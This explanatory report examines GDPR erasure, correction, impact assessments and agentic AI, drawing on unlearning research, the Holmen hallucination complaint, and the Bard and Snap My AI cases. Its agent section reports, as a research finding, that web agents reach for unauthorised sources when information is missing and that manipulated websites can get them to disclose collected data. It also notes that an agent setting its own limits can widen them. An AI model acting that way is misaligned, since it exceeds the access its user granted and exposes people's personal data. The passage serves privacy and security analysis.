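*Machine Unlearning* proposes a method that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer randomly divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. The system answers each question by combining all the models' answers, for example by majority vote. If someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's data.

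With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together, because they usually fall in different shards. For *S* shards and *K* randomly placed deletions, the expected share of the data to retrain on is approximately:

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*

| Deletions handled together, with 20 shards | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
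| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

A popular chatbot's developer could easily receive 50 requests in a month. One person's request can also require several deletions. If seven websites had copied Hanna's post and the copies had landed in shards at random, removing them all would mean retraining on about 30% of the data. The developer could reduce the work further by saving each model at intervals during training and restarting from the last version saved before training reached the deleted item, but for a single request this makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average.

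Sharding also makes the system less accurate, since each model learns from only a fraction of the data. In the paper's tests on simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over five percentage points. The loss was greater on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model had the right category among its five best guesses 93% of the time, and sharding reduced this by 12 to 16 points, depending on how the researchers combined the models' answers. Writing text about any subject is more complex than either task, so a general-purpose model would probably lose a lot of accuracy. A developer also cannot apply sharding to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

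#### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) showed that exact deletion is possible in a language model with billions of parameters if the developer prepares for it. Abdullah X trained Pythia 2.8B, an existing open model, on a further 20,256 pieces of text while software recorded the order of the texts, the random numbers used and the size of each adjustment. Abdullah X then deleted a random 5% of the texts and repeated the run from a stored copy of the model, leaving a blank in place of each deleted text. All 2.8 billion parameters of the resulting model exactly matched those from a separate reference run in which the deleted texts had no effect.

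This saved almost no time, since the original run took 3,183 seconds and the replay took 3,136. A replay has to start before the earliest deleted text, because everything the model learned afterwards may depend on it. If *m* deleted texts are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the developer must on average repeat about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run, which is half for one text and 95% for 20. Seven copies of Hanna's post would mean repeating about 88%. Replay takes less computation when the deleted texts all come late in training. In a test on a smaller model, removing a block of such texts required 41% of the steps.

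The method requires the developer to have kept the records and a copy of the model from before the deleted data first appeared, and to use the same software and type of processor. Abdullah X tested it on one processor at a time, whereas developers train the largest models on thousands. The experiment also removed texts only from Pythia's additional training, so everything the model had learned earlier remained. The records still list an identifier for each deleted text, and Abdullah X warns that this could conflict with a deletion policy if the identifier reveals who the person is.

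Exact deletion is much more realistic for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because fine-tuning uses less data and takes less computation to repeat. Abdullah X's whole fine-tuning run took 53 minutes. Other researchers have designed systems that keep each group of private data in its own small add-on to the model, so a developer can retrain only that add-on. A company that tuned a model on patients' letters could therefore plan from the start to honour patients' erasure requests.

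### Changing a model that already exists

Approximate unlearning tries to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the unwanted text, changing the parameters so that the model is less likely to generate it. Other methods combine this with further training on text the developer wants to keep, so that the model loses fewer of its other abilities.

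In *UCD*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) compared several methods for removing training data from Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They used BBC news articles published after Meta had collected the model's original training data, so they could be sure which versions of the model had learned from them. They tried to remove some of the articles while keeping others, and compared the results with a model that had never trained on the removed ones.

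| Method | Repeats removed articles word for word | Answers questions about removed articles | Answers questions about kept articles | Privacy leakage (retraining = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the articles | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation, with training on kept text | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 64.6 |
| UCD | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 9.6 |

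The retrained model scored 38 on questions about articles it had never seen, presumably because it could guess some answers or had learned them elsewhere. A successful deletion should therefore produce a score near 38, and a score of zero is a bad sign. Gradient ascent scored zero on both the removed articles and the articles to be kept, so it had severely damaged the model's knowledge of the news in general. Negative preference optimisation, which treats the removed articles as examples of what not to write, did less damage. But it had the highest score for privacy leakage, which measures how well someone could tell whether the articles had been in the training data. A patient whose letter helped to train a health model might care about such leakage even if the model never repeated the letter.

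UCD, the researchers' own method, came closest to retraining, but it leaves the main model unchanged. It uses two smaller models, one tuned on the articles to be removed and the other on the articles to be kept. As the main model generates each word, UCD lowers the probability of any word to which the first small model gives a higher probability than the second does. To hide Hanna's post with UCD, a developer would have to train an extra model on the post and keep that model running.

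#### Whether the information stays or returns

A deleted item can still influence a model if similar items remain in the training data. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built three collections of images and one of questions and answers, in which each item to be deleted had several close variants, such as slightly altered pictures or paraphrased questions. They deleted the item but kept the variants, then measured how much the model still reflected the original. Most deletion methods left some of the item's influence in the model, and so did retraining an image model from scratch. The researchers did not retrain the language models, because of the cost.

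This finding covers two situations in Hanna's case. A forum reply that mentions her diabetes is also her personal data, so a developer that left it in the training set has not erased all of her data. Other gardeners' posts about their own numb fingers have a similar effect on the model, but Hanna has no right to have those erased.

Some information can also come back after a deletion that seems to have worked. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 187 works, attribute this partly to researchers usually testing the model only as it stands, without checking whether a small change to its parameters would restore the deleted information. In their own test on an image classifier, only one of three approximate methods stayed close to a retrained model under such changes.

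Mathematical guarantees would be better evidence, but they are scarce for large language models. Some methods come with a proof that the adjusted model is statistically close to a retrained one, a guarantee similar in form to VaultGemma's privacy guarantee. *Unlearning in LLMs* warns that differential privacy's guarantees weaken for models of this size. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) proves how closely an efficient method can approach retraining, but the proof assumes far fewer parameters than data points. Moreover, the method is meant to correct the bias that misleading data cause, which does not require removing every trace of a person.

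Some researchers argue that a model trained with differential privacy needs no unlearning, because no single example influences it much. *Machine Unlearning* rejects this because only an ε of zero would rule out any influence, and a model trained that way could learn nothing from its data. Unlearning may still be legally unnecessary, because Hanna's right to erasure does not extend to the model if the remaining risk to her is small enough for the model to count as anonymous under the EDPB's test.

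### Blocking the answer

An output filter is faster and cheaper than any of these methods. It can work well for Hanna's phone number, which has a fixed form that the filter can match exactly.

A filter for her illness is harder to build. Her post never gives her name, so blocking her name would not stop an answer about "the diabetic teacher at the primary school". A filter broad enough to catch every description of her would also block harmless answers about the school. Filtering a common name affects everybody who shares it. Bogen and colleagues add that a system often has to keep information to recognise and block it. The developer might therefore end up keeping a list of people who requested erasure and the facts they wanted erased.

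A filter also does nothing about copies of the model that other people run from published weights.

Even so, European law has accepted something similar for search engines. In a 2019 case about Google, the CJEU ruled that when a search engine must remove links from the results for a person's name, it must do so in its versions for all EU countries but need not do so worldwide. It must also take measures that prevent or "seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links. Bogen and colleagues regard output suppression as the closest equivalent for a language model, since the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data.

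The precedent is weaker than that comparison suggests. The dispute was about geography, so the court did not have to decide whether hiding information is an adequate substitute for deleting it. A search engine links to pages that other organisations publish, and a person can ask those organisations to take them down, whereas if a model has memorised Hanna's post, the developer itself holds a copy.

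### Is reasonable effort enough?

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers expect unlearning to remove one forbidden ability from a model and leave the rest intact, and that no technique can do this. Removing data from training does not fully control the model's answers. Suppose a developer retrains its model without Hanna's post, and a colleague then asks why a teacher of her age might have lost feeling in her fingertips. The model may well suggest diabetes, because it has learned about the symptom from other people's data and the colleague has supplied the facts about Hanna. Blocking the answer instead leaves her data in the model. Both approaches can also change answers about unrelated subjects in ways that are hard to predict.

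The importance of each failure depends on the complaint. If Hanna objects that the developer had no right to use her post, removing it from training would resolve her complaint, even if the model could still output guesses about her illness. If she is afraid of her colleagues finding out, she will care more about the model's answers. A developer that meets one of these demands may be tempted to claim that it has met both.

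Bogen and colleagues conclude that courts and regulators should ask developers for reasonable best efforts. A developer might have to remove the specific data and suppress related answers, and regulators would not then seek massive fines if the model still produced something similar. Regulators could judge the result by how hard the information is to extract afterwards. Bogen and colleagues also expected little technical improvement soon. Exact replay and UCD are limited advances, but neither makes it cheap to remove one person's data from a large pretrained model.

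The GDPR supports this approach more clearly for corrections than for erasure. The accuracy principle requires a controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data. Article 17, on erasure, is stricter. The controller must erase the data when a person has valid grounds and none of the listed exceptions applies, and technical difficulty is not one of those exceptions. The article refers to reasonable steps only where a controller has made the data public and must tell others about the request. A developer that has published a model containing personal data might therefore have to try to notify the people who downloaded it.

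Authorities have enough discretion over orders and fines to apply a reasonableness standard to erasure anyway, and given the state of the technology they will probably have to. The risk is that a developer could build a model from which nothing can be deleted and then argue that deletion is impossible. Because sharding, replay and separate add-ons have to be in place before training starts, an authority should ask what the developer could reasonably have done at that point. A company that mixed its customers' conversations into a model when it could have kept them in a replaceable add-on would have a weak excuse, while a developer that trained on billions of scraped pages would have a much better one.

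The Digital Omnibus would make part of this compromise explicit by letting developers protect incidental special category data that they cannot reasonably erase. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), the Council's mid-2026 text tightened the Commission's "disproportionate effort" test by requiring that erasure be impossible or "manifestly disproportionate". The developer would also have to check its safeguards regularly and document the results throughout the system's life. Those checks would help Hanna, because filters can stop working when a developer updates its model. But the proposal would also legally allow the developer to keep information about her diabetes in the model as long as it stayed out of the answers.

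Her right to object would change less. The same article calls that right "largely theoretical" after training, since the developer has no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. An objection is most effective before the next training run, so its effect depends heavily on whether people hear about that run in time.

### When the model is wrong about someone

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, the answer correctly gave his hometown and the number and sex of his children, which made the false claims more believable.

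noyb complained about the wrong date of birth in 2024. In March 2025, it filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with the data protection authority of Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. Dawn reported that noyb wants the authority to fine OpenAI and make it erase the false answer and fine-tune its model against such errors. OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing Holmen's case and researching ways to make its models more accurate. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that the complaint had moved to Ireland's DPC by October 2026.

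Jansen argues that whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. A user who asks for a comic story about a neighbour knows that the result is made up. The answer about Holmen gave his full name, real details of his family and a specific prison sentence in reply to a factual question, so it should count as personal data. noyb's lawyer argues that a small notice warning users that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the accuracy principle. That seems right, because readers cannot tell from the notice which parts of an answer are false.

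It is much less clear what a correction would involve. In an ordinary database, someone finds the wrong entry and changes it, but ChatGPT probably had no such entry for Holmen. Jansen explains that a hallucination is new content generated by the model, not a mistake copied from its training data. heise online describes a related case in which ChatGPT falsely presented a court reporter as a criminal by confusing him with the cases in his articles. The articles could all have been accurate, in which case correcting the training data would have achieved nothing.

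OpenAI has since connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer calls Holmen a murderer. In *AI hallucinations*, noyb welcomes this but objects that the incorrect data may remain in the model, and that Holmen cannot be sure they are gone unless OpenAI retrains it. noyb adds that OpenAI by default trains on what people type into ChatGPT, and that people cannot check what OpenAI holds about them because it does not comply with the right of access.

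noyb is right that search does not repair the underlying model, which might still produce the false story when it answers without searching. Retraining is a doubtful remedy, however. If the murders were never in the training data, there is nothing to leave out the next time, and a new model could invent a different crime. The correct details about his family are another matter, because they may have come from the training data, and he could ask OpenAI to erase them.

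The DPC could order OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from making the false claim about Holmen. A filter on his name would largely achieve this, but it would not protect other people about whom a chatbot invents a conviction. The fine-tuning that noyb wants could do more if OpenAI trained the model to decline questions about private individuals unless it had found a reliable source. ChatGPT would then answer fewer harmless questions, but the change would also protect people who have never asked a chatbot about themselves.

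## Do impact assessments change what developers build?

Erasure and correction deal with a model that already exists, whereas a developer must write an impact assessment before processing any personal data, when it can still change the design easily. This could make the assessment the GDPR duty that most influences what developers build. But a developer can also treat it as a form to fill in just before launch.

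### From trigger to consultation

Under Article 35, a developer first decides whether its processing is risky enough to need an assessment. Using new technologies makes this more likely, and some processing always requires one, including large-scale use of special category data. Most general-purpose models will probably need an assessment. France's CNIL presumes that developing such models requires one, according to the *AI Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template* from Aona AI, a compliance vendor.

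The assessment must have four parts. UK law words them as the GDPR does, and the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), about a chatbot on Snapchat, explains what the British regulator expects in each:

- Description: what data the developer collects and why, how many people they concern, who can see them and how long the developer keeps them. It also covers the context, such as public worries about the technology.
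- Necessity and proportionality: whether the processing will achieve its purpose, and whether another reasonable method would give the same result.
- Risks: how likely and how severe each possible harm is. The ICO includes harm to any right under the European Convention on Human Rights, not only to privacy.
- Measures: the options for reducing each risk and how far they would reduce it. The developer may take their cost into account.

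Article 36 requires the developer to consult its authority if the assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures" to mitigate it. Read literally, that would cover every project that needs safeguards, but the ICO looks at the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Under the GDPR, the authority has up to eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can use any of its powers, including a ban.

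The developer rates its own risks, so it largely decides whether this consultation happens. If it rates the remaining risk "high", it may wait 14 weeks for an answer, but with a "medium" rating it can launch at once, and the authority may never see the document.

Such ratings are also ambiguous in the same way as the EDPB's test for anonymous models. A harm that is "remote" in any one conversation can be nearly certain to happen to at least one of a chatbot's users, and a one-word rating doesn't show which probability the developer meant.

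### Assessing a model before anyone has used it

A developer can assess a good deal before it knows what its customers will do with a model. In its draft on scraping, the EDPB recommends that developers map and inventory the data they plan to use, choose reliable sources, record the date of each item and validate the data before training. These steps don't depend on the model's later uses, although other questions in an assessment do.

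| Question | Before training | Once a company has chosen a use |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data are involved? | The websites and rough numbers of people, but few names | The product's users and the people they mention |
| How much is sensitive? | An estimate from a random sample | What users tend to confide in this product |
| Could the model reveal it? | A plan for filters and for memorisation tests during training | Tests with realistic questions |
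| Could someone suffer from a decision? | Only a list of foreseeable cases | Who decides, about whom and with what right of appeal |

Before training, a developer could work out that gardening forums contain remarks about health and plan for posts like Hanna's. It could also foresee that employers might use the model to rank job applicants. But it could not estimate how often the model would mark down someone like Inês for the wording of her cover letter, because that depends on the employer's instructions and on whether a person checks the ranking. The employer has to assess that risk, though it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

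A developer that is uncertain how its model will be used therefore has good reason to do the assessment in stages rather than skip it. Article 35 lets one assessment cover a set of similar operations, so the developer could write one for collection and training and another for each product. The article also requires a review when the risk changes. The danger is that the developer leaves harmful uses to the product assessments, and then treats the model as fixed when writing them.

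### Ireland's account of 180 AI products

Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services and reviewed thousands of pages of risk assessments, briefings and other compliance documents. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, and the products ranged from language models to facial recognition and age checks. AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with companies, and 79% of those AI dealings concern generative AI, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

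The Data Protection Commission (DPC) calls this supervision a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and keeps it separate from formal inquiries. It had 1,222 such engagements in 2025, including 498 with multinational technology companies, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The DPC started 57% of these, and companies started the rest. In one, the DPC reviewed OpenAI's impact assessment for ChatGPT Agent before the EU launch, according to McCann FitzGerald.

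Most of the DPC's AI engagements ended in recommendations. Transparency came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how to evade a detection system. The DPC warned companies against notices that are hard to find, that don't address users, or that belong to features people never open. It also told them that explaining afterwards doesn't make up for failing to inform people beforehand.

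If nearly three quarters of the decisions involved transparency, many of the resulting improvements were probably to notices, which don't change the data or the model. For example, after the DPC raised concerns about transparency and retention in Etsy's chatbot, Etsy added a link to its help centre and a reference to how long it keeps data, according to Arthur Cox.

The DPC also says it is ready to intervene urgently when a company has not dealt with serious risks. It did so twice in 2024, when Meta paused its training plans and when the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an order against X. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran calls the court application unprecedented.

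This is the DPC's account of its own work, and the DPC decides what counts as a "significant improvement". There is no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same companies would have launched without supervision, or how these products differ from similar ones that the DPC never reviewed. Companies that approach a regulator voluntarily may be the ones most willing to change anyway, and a company that expects to be asked for concessions can include things in its first draft that it is willing to give up. The amount of documentation is not very impressive either, since even 10,000 pages would average only about 56 per product, and the ICO's decision on a single chatbot runs to 61.

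A count of products that companies altered, delayed or dropped, with the reason in each case, would be much better evidence. The December 2026 announcement by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) is closer to this, because it concerns a specific plan that companies dropped, to train on private messages. But they dropped it after the DPC had told them that such training would break the GDPR. The DPC credited its "extensive engagement" with them and did not mention impact assessments.

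### Bard's month-long delay

In June 2023, Google told the DPC that it would launch its chatbot Bard in the EU that week. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, said it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment, as Silicon Republic reported. The DPC asked for the documents "as a matter of urgency", according to Gizmodo, and Google put off the launch. The same week, the ICO (2023) wrote to Google to ask for copies of any impact assessments for Bard or for PaLM 2, the language model behind it.

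Google announced Bard's EU launch on 13 July, about a month late. Akin's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) quotes the DPC's summary of what Google had changed, "in particular increased transparency and changes to controls for users". Users could now find out how Google used their data and opt out of some uses.

The opt-out changed the product as well as the paperwork, and people who find it and choose it can keep their data out of those uses. The DPC mentioned no change to the model, which Google had already trained. The DPC's questions clearly caused the delay, but Google may well have written an assessment by then, since Doyle said only that the DPC had not seen one. The case is therefore good evidence that an authority can delay a release by asking for an assessment, but only weak evidence that writing one changes what a developer builds.

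### PaLM 2 and the assessment before training

An impact assessment of a chatbot comes too late to affect the data used to develop its model. Since 12 September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024) has been investigating whether Google had to carry out an assessment before it used Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, and whether Google complied.

Google had already replaced PaLM 2 with its Gemini models by then, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. The timeline in the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists final decisions on TikTok, Ireland's public services card and two educational bodies, but none on PaLM 2. The DPC had 87 statutory inquiries open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*. It appears to have issued no decision on PaLM 2 by December 2026, more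 than two years after the inquiry began.

The DPC's decision can no longer change PaLM 2, but it could establish that developers must assess a general-purpose model before they start collecting its training data, which would matter for every later model. The GDPR caps fines for a missing assessment at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, half the maximum for breaching the Article 5 principles.

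### Snap's five assessments of one chatbot

The public record is much fuller for My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology that Snap added to its messaging app Snapchat in 2023. Snap began considering such a feature in January. Its first impact assessment is dated 24 February, three days before it released My AI to paying subscribers. Over the next seven weeks, about 35% of the chatbot's average daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17. Snap opened it to all UK users on 19 April.

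When the ICO asked informally for the assessment in May, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". Two days after its request, the ICO formally demanded every version, and it eventually received four. The third is dated the same day as the ICO's demand, and the fourth the same day as Snap's first reply. In October the ICO provisionally found all four inadequate. It proposed to make Snap stop processing British users' data for My AI until the ICO had accepted a new assessment. Snap sent a fifth in November.

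| Required part | The ICO's criticism of the earlier versions | The fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Did not adequately explain how Snap used messages for advertising or how long it kept data | Followed messages step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the adverts, and gave retention periods |
| Necessity | Did not consider how generative AI might change what people share | Compared My AI with ordinary search and predicted that users would be "more tentative" |
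| Risks | Gave one-word ratings without reasons | Explained seven general risks and checked the chatbot against the 15 principles of the UK's children's code |
| Measures | At first listed none specifically for teenagers | Listed age-based instructions to the chatbot, a notice written for teenagers, tools for parents and limits on homework help |

Most of this was a better description of a chatbot that millions of people could already use. Snap also made some changes to the product. In December 2023 it reworded the notice that users see when they first open My AI. Its early assessments had relied on a warning in that notice against sharing sensitive information, but Snap had since moved the warning to a support page. In February 2024 it told the ICO that parents could now switch My AI off on a teenager's account. This changed how Snap offers the chatbot, and the timing suggests that the investigation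 caused the change, though Snap might have made it anyway. The ICO recorded no change to OpenAI's model.

The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or an order. It checked whether Snap had considered the right questions, and expressly made no finding on several of the answers. It did not judge whether users really would be more tentative with a chatbot that Snap's own documents described as an "AI best friend". It also did not decide whether Snap could lawfully keep conversations until the user deleted them or closed the account. English case law sets a similarly modest standard, requiring a company to use reasonable judgment after reasonable enquiry.

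An outsider would struggle to reproduce the risk scores even in the fifth version of Snap's assessment. Snap rated the risk of teenagers seeing unsuitable content as "probable" and "significant", and scored it as high before safeguards. It gave the risk from sensitive data the same two ratings but scored it as medium. The scores may differ because "probable" in the second case described people sharing sensitive data, not the harm that might follow.

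The first four versions had also rated the risk to teenagers as "high" after safeguards, which should have led Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap replied that staff had meant to write "medium" and had copied the mistake from one version to the next, and a senior executive confirmed this in a signed statement. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted it, so it found no breach of the duty to consult. The error may have been genuine, but if nobody at Snap noticed for three months that the assessment rated the risk to teenagers as high, the assessment was probably not guiding the chatbot's design.

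Snap's best defence is that the detailed privacy reviews were in separate internal documents, which the assessment only linked to. The assessment may therefore understate what Snap's engineers considered before launch.

The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) urged developers to deal with such risks before bringing products to market, but the outcome of the Snap investigation gives them little reason to do so. Snap launched My AI with an assessment that the ICO provisionally found inadequate, kept the chatbot running throughout the investigation, and avoided any penalty by writing a better assessment nine months later. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons nevertheless warned against dismissing the outcome as "nothing to see here", and the ICO continued to scrutinise My AI under other parts of the law.

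### Written by the developer, read by the authority

Critics of impact assessments object that the company with the most to gain from a launch describes the product, rates its dangers and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish their assessments, and few do. Without the assessment, neither Hanna nor a researcher can check whether the developer considered old forum posts. The Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR remains ‘fundamental’ to AI regulation* quotes the lawyer Deirdre Kilroy, who observed that organisations sometimes complete assessments "almost as a matter of rote".

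Kilroy also gave the usual reply, that the assessment is "what the regulator will look for when there's a problem". The My AI case supports this. The ICO compared the safeguards Snap had listed with those in the app and discovered that the warning had moved. It could also see how little Snap had written about teenagers before giving them the chatbot. Without a duty to write these things down, the ICO would have had to reconstruct this information from interviews and emails. Proving that an assessment is missing or careless can also be easier than proving that a company balanced interests unfairly, which gives an authority a quick way to start a case.

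This makes assessments useful for enforcement, but only when an authority asks for them and acts on them. A developer that expects nobody to ask has much less reason to let the assessment change its plans. Publishing a summary would help, since journalists and privacy groups could compare the promised safeguards with the product. Developers would object that publishing the full assessment could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. That is a fair reason to leave out some technical details, but not the list of data sources or the risks to children.

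There is little systematic evidence on whether impact assessments change AI products, and the three cases don't provide it because authorities had intervened in all of them. A useful study would also include products that no authority had questioned. Researchers could compare successive versions of each assessment with design records from the same weeks, and count the data sources or features that the developer dropped after someone identified a risk. They would need the companies' cooperation or an authority's powers to get those records. Even the date of the first version would be informative, because an assessment written three days before launch can hardly have shaped the design.

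## Can these rules govern agents that choose their own steps?

An impact assessment works best when a developer can describe in advance what its product will do with data. An agent makes this difficult because it decides many of the details while it works. It may open different files and contact different websites for two people who give it the same instruction.

Two regulators published long texts on data protection and agentic AI early in 2026. The UK's ICO published its report on 8 January, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and the main chapter is *Data protection and privacy risks*. Spain's authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), published its 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) on 18 February, according to Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection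 Perspective*.

Both authorities apply the existing rules to agents and hold organisations responsible for what their agents do. Neither text is a ruling, and Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO did not intend its report as "guidance". Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* reports that the Dutch authority also warned in February about agents with broad access to people's systems.

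### Booking one medical appointment

Suppose Hanna, the teacher with diabetes, gives an agent access to her email, calendar and browser. She types, "Book my diabetes check-up before the end of January, outside school hours."

| Step | What the agent reads | What it keeps or passes on | Whose data | Probable controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the instruction | Her request | Sends it to a language model, often on another company's servers | Hanna | The company that runs the agent |
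| Searches her email | The clinic's last letter, and a friend's message about her own treatment there | Keeps the clinic's web address and Hanna's patient number | Hanna, her friend, the nurse who signed the letter | The agent company |
| Checks her calendar | Her free afternoons, and a reminder to cover for a colleague who is having chemotherapy | Keeps three possible times | Hanna, her colleague | The agent company |
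| Fills in the clinic's form | The questions on the form | Sends her name, date of birth, patient number and preferred time | Hanna | The agent company for sending the data, the clinic for its own records |
| Finishes | The confirmation | Adds a calendar entry, saves the note "diabetic, prefers Thursdays" and logs every step | Hanna, and anyone whose messages are in the log | The agent company |

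The GDPR's household exemption covers Hanna, but under one of the regulation's recitals it does not extend to companies that provide the means for personal activities. The agent company could argue that it is only a processor carrying out Hanna's instructions. That is plausible for the email search, which she more or less asked for, but much less so for the note and the log, because the company decided that the agent would keep them and for how long.

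The AEPD's guidance covers organisations' use of agents and excludes household use. It advises organisations to imagine a person or an outside firm doing the agent's job. In its main example, an agent finds a business trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks route conditions, buys the tickets and sends the employee the itinerary. An office assistant or a travel agency could do the same with the same data. The employer is the controller in each case, and a company that supplies the whole agent as a service is a processor, as the travel agency would be. If Hanna's school used an agent to arrange a medical examination for her, the school would be the controller.

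The same comparison helps classify the other services an agent contacts. A website that gives the clinic's opening hours without identifying the user has no role under the GDPR. A translation service that receives Hanna's letter on the school's behalf is a processor. A clinic or insurer that receives her data for its own purposes is a separate controller. The comparison is less useful for the data the agent's own software generates. A human assistant who glanced at the friend's message would probably forget it, whereas the agent may copy the whole text into a log. The AEPD therefore tells organisations to assess this additional processing separately.

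Other people's health data are the hardest part of the booking to justify. Hanna can give explicit consent for her own data but not for her friend's, and the friend did not make her treatment public by writing to one person about it. On a strict reading, Article 9 gives the agent company no obvious exception for opening the friend's message. Email providers have long stored and indexed such messages, so a court would probably look for a way to allow a search that Hanna could have done herself. It would have less reason to let the company keep the message afterwards.

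The friend is also unlikely to find out. The ICO calls this "invisible processing" and notes that the duty to inform people applies even when an organisation has no relationship with them.

### Why a task can have a narrower purpose than training

An agent's use of personal data can be easier to check than a model's training, because the agent's task can have a much more specific purpose. The purposes that regulators accept for training a general-purpose model rule out very few uses of data. If the task is to "book Hanna's diabetes check-up before the end of January", nearly all uses are ruled out, and someone can check afterwards whether the booking required each of the agent's steps. Reading the clinic's letter was clearly necessary. Reading about the friend's treatment was not, unless the agent had to open the message to find out what it contained.

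A task may require only a small part of the data an agent can use. *AgentLeak* (2026) contains 1,000 test scenarios, and one sample instruction is to schedule a patient's follow-up appointment based on lab results and arrange insurance checks with the billing department. In the median scenario, the agent can reach 29 pieces of sensitive information and needs three of them.

The AEPD also applies minimisation to each operation within a task. An agent checking the grammar of an email does not need the recipient's name. It needs the name to send the email, but has no reason to analyse the text at that point. To find out whether an employee is on a guest list, an agent could ask the organiser about that employee instead of downloading the list. Hanna's agent could check whether she is free on Thursday at four without reading the calendar entry about her colleague.

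An agent may use less data than a person would. The AEPD suggests that when an agent visits websites in place of an employee, the sites may be unable to profile the employee through cookies. It also suggests that an agent can hide irrelevant details from the official who has to sign a decision.

### Open goals, long memories and free choice of tools

These advantages depend on the task staying narrow. If Hanna tells the agent to "look after my health", her pharmacy receipts, her step counts and her messages about stress at work are all arguably relevant. The ICO warns that organisations may set purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do, and tells them not to give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". A company's stated purpose of "providing a personal assistant" has much the same problem as a developer's of "developing a generative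 AI model".

Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted disagreed, because agents perform better with more context. Hanna's agent, for example, might book a time during lessons if it didn't know her timetable. That is a reason to give it the timetable, but only a weak reason to give it permanent access to her whole mailbox. Others suggested that people could grant an agent more access as it proved reliable.

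Long-term memory also weakens the link to the task. The note "diabetic, prefers Thursdays" is no longer necessary once the clinic has confirmed the booking, but the agent keeps it for future tasks that nobody has specified. If Hanna later asks for life insurance quotes, the agent may enter her diabetes in a comparison site's form before she has decided whether to apply. Errors last longer too. An agent that confused the friend's treatment with Hanna's could repeat the mistake in every later task, and the ICO expects wrong information in memory to affect many decisions.

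Researchers have begun to audit what commercial agents remember. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) covers five of them in about 3,800 conversations. In one comparison, the companion app Replika stored every personal attribute the testers presented, in every condition.

When an agent chooses its own tools, the company cannot list in advance who will receive the data. Suppose the agent has not found the insurance number requested on the clinic's form. A person might stop and ask Hanna, but an agent trying hard to finish may search her tax folder. *GapLeak* (2026) examines this problem in web agents. When information is missing, they turn to sources they are not authorised to use, and a manipulated website can then get them to disclose what they have collected. Telling the agents to use as little data as possible, without blocking their access to these sources, helped only partly and made them complete fewer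 tasks.

### Controls on what an agent can reach and do

Permissions for each task address this by blocking access to sources the task doesn't require. Hanna's agent could have access only to messages from the clinic and the free times in her calendar, and lose that access when the clinic confirms the appointment. The AEPD recommends "need to know" policies for each use, a list of approved services, and filters on the data that pass between steps. The ICO also suggests that an agent could ask a person before opening personal information.

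Somebody has to set these permissions, and Hanna probably won't do it for every errand. The ICO doubts that the public has the skills to govern an agent without help, so it expects suppliers to build in suitable controls before they sell one. A company could use software to derive the permissions from each instruction. That software should be separate from the agent, since an agent that sets its own limits can also widen them.

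Dividing an agent's memory limits what carries over from one task to the next. The AEPD describes a range of designs, from a single store where an organisation keeps everything and the agent picks out what it needs, to memory divided by purpose, case and user. With divided memory, the agent could use the note about Hanna's diabetes for clinic bookings but not for insurance quotes. The AEPD also recommends fixed deletion dates and an option to switch off long-term memory, which it distinguishes from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored.

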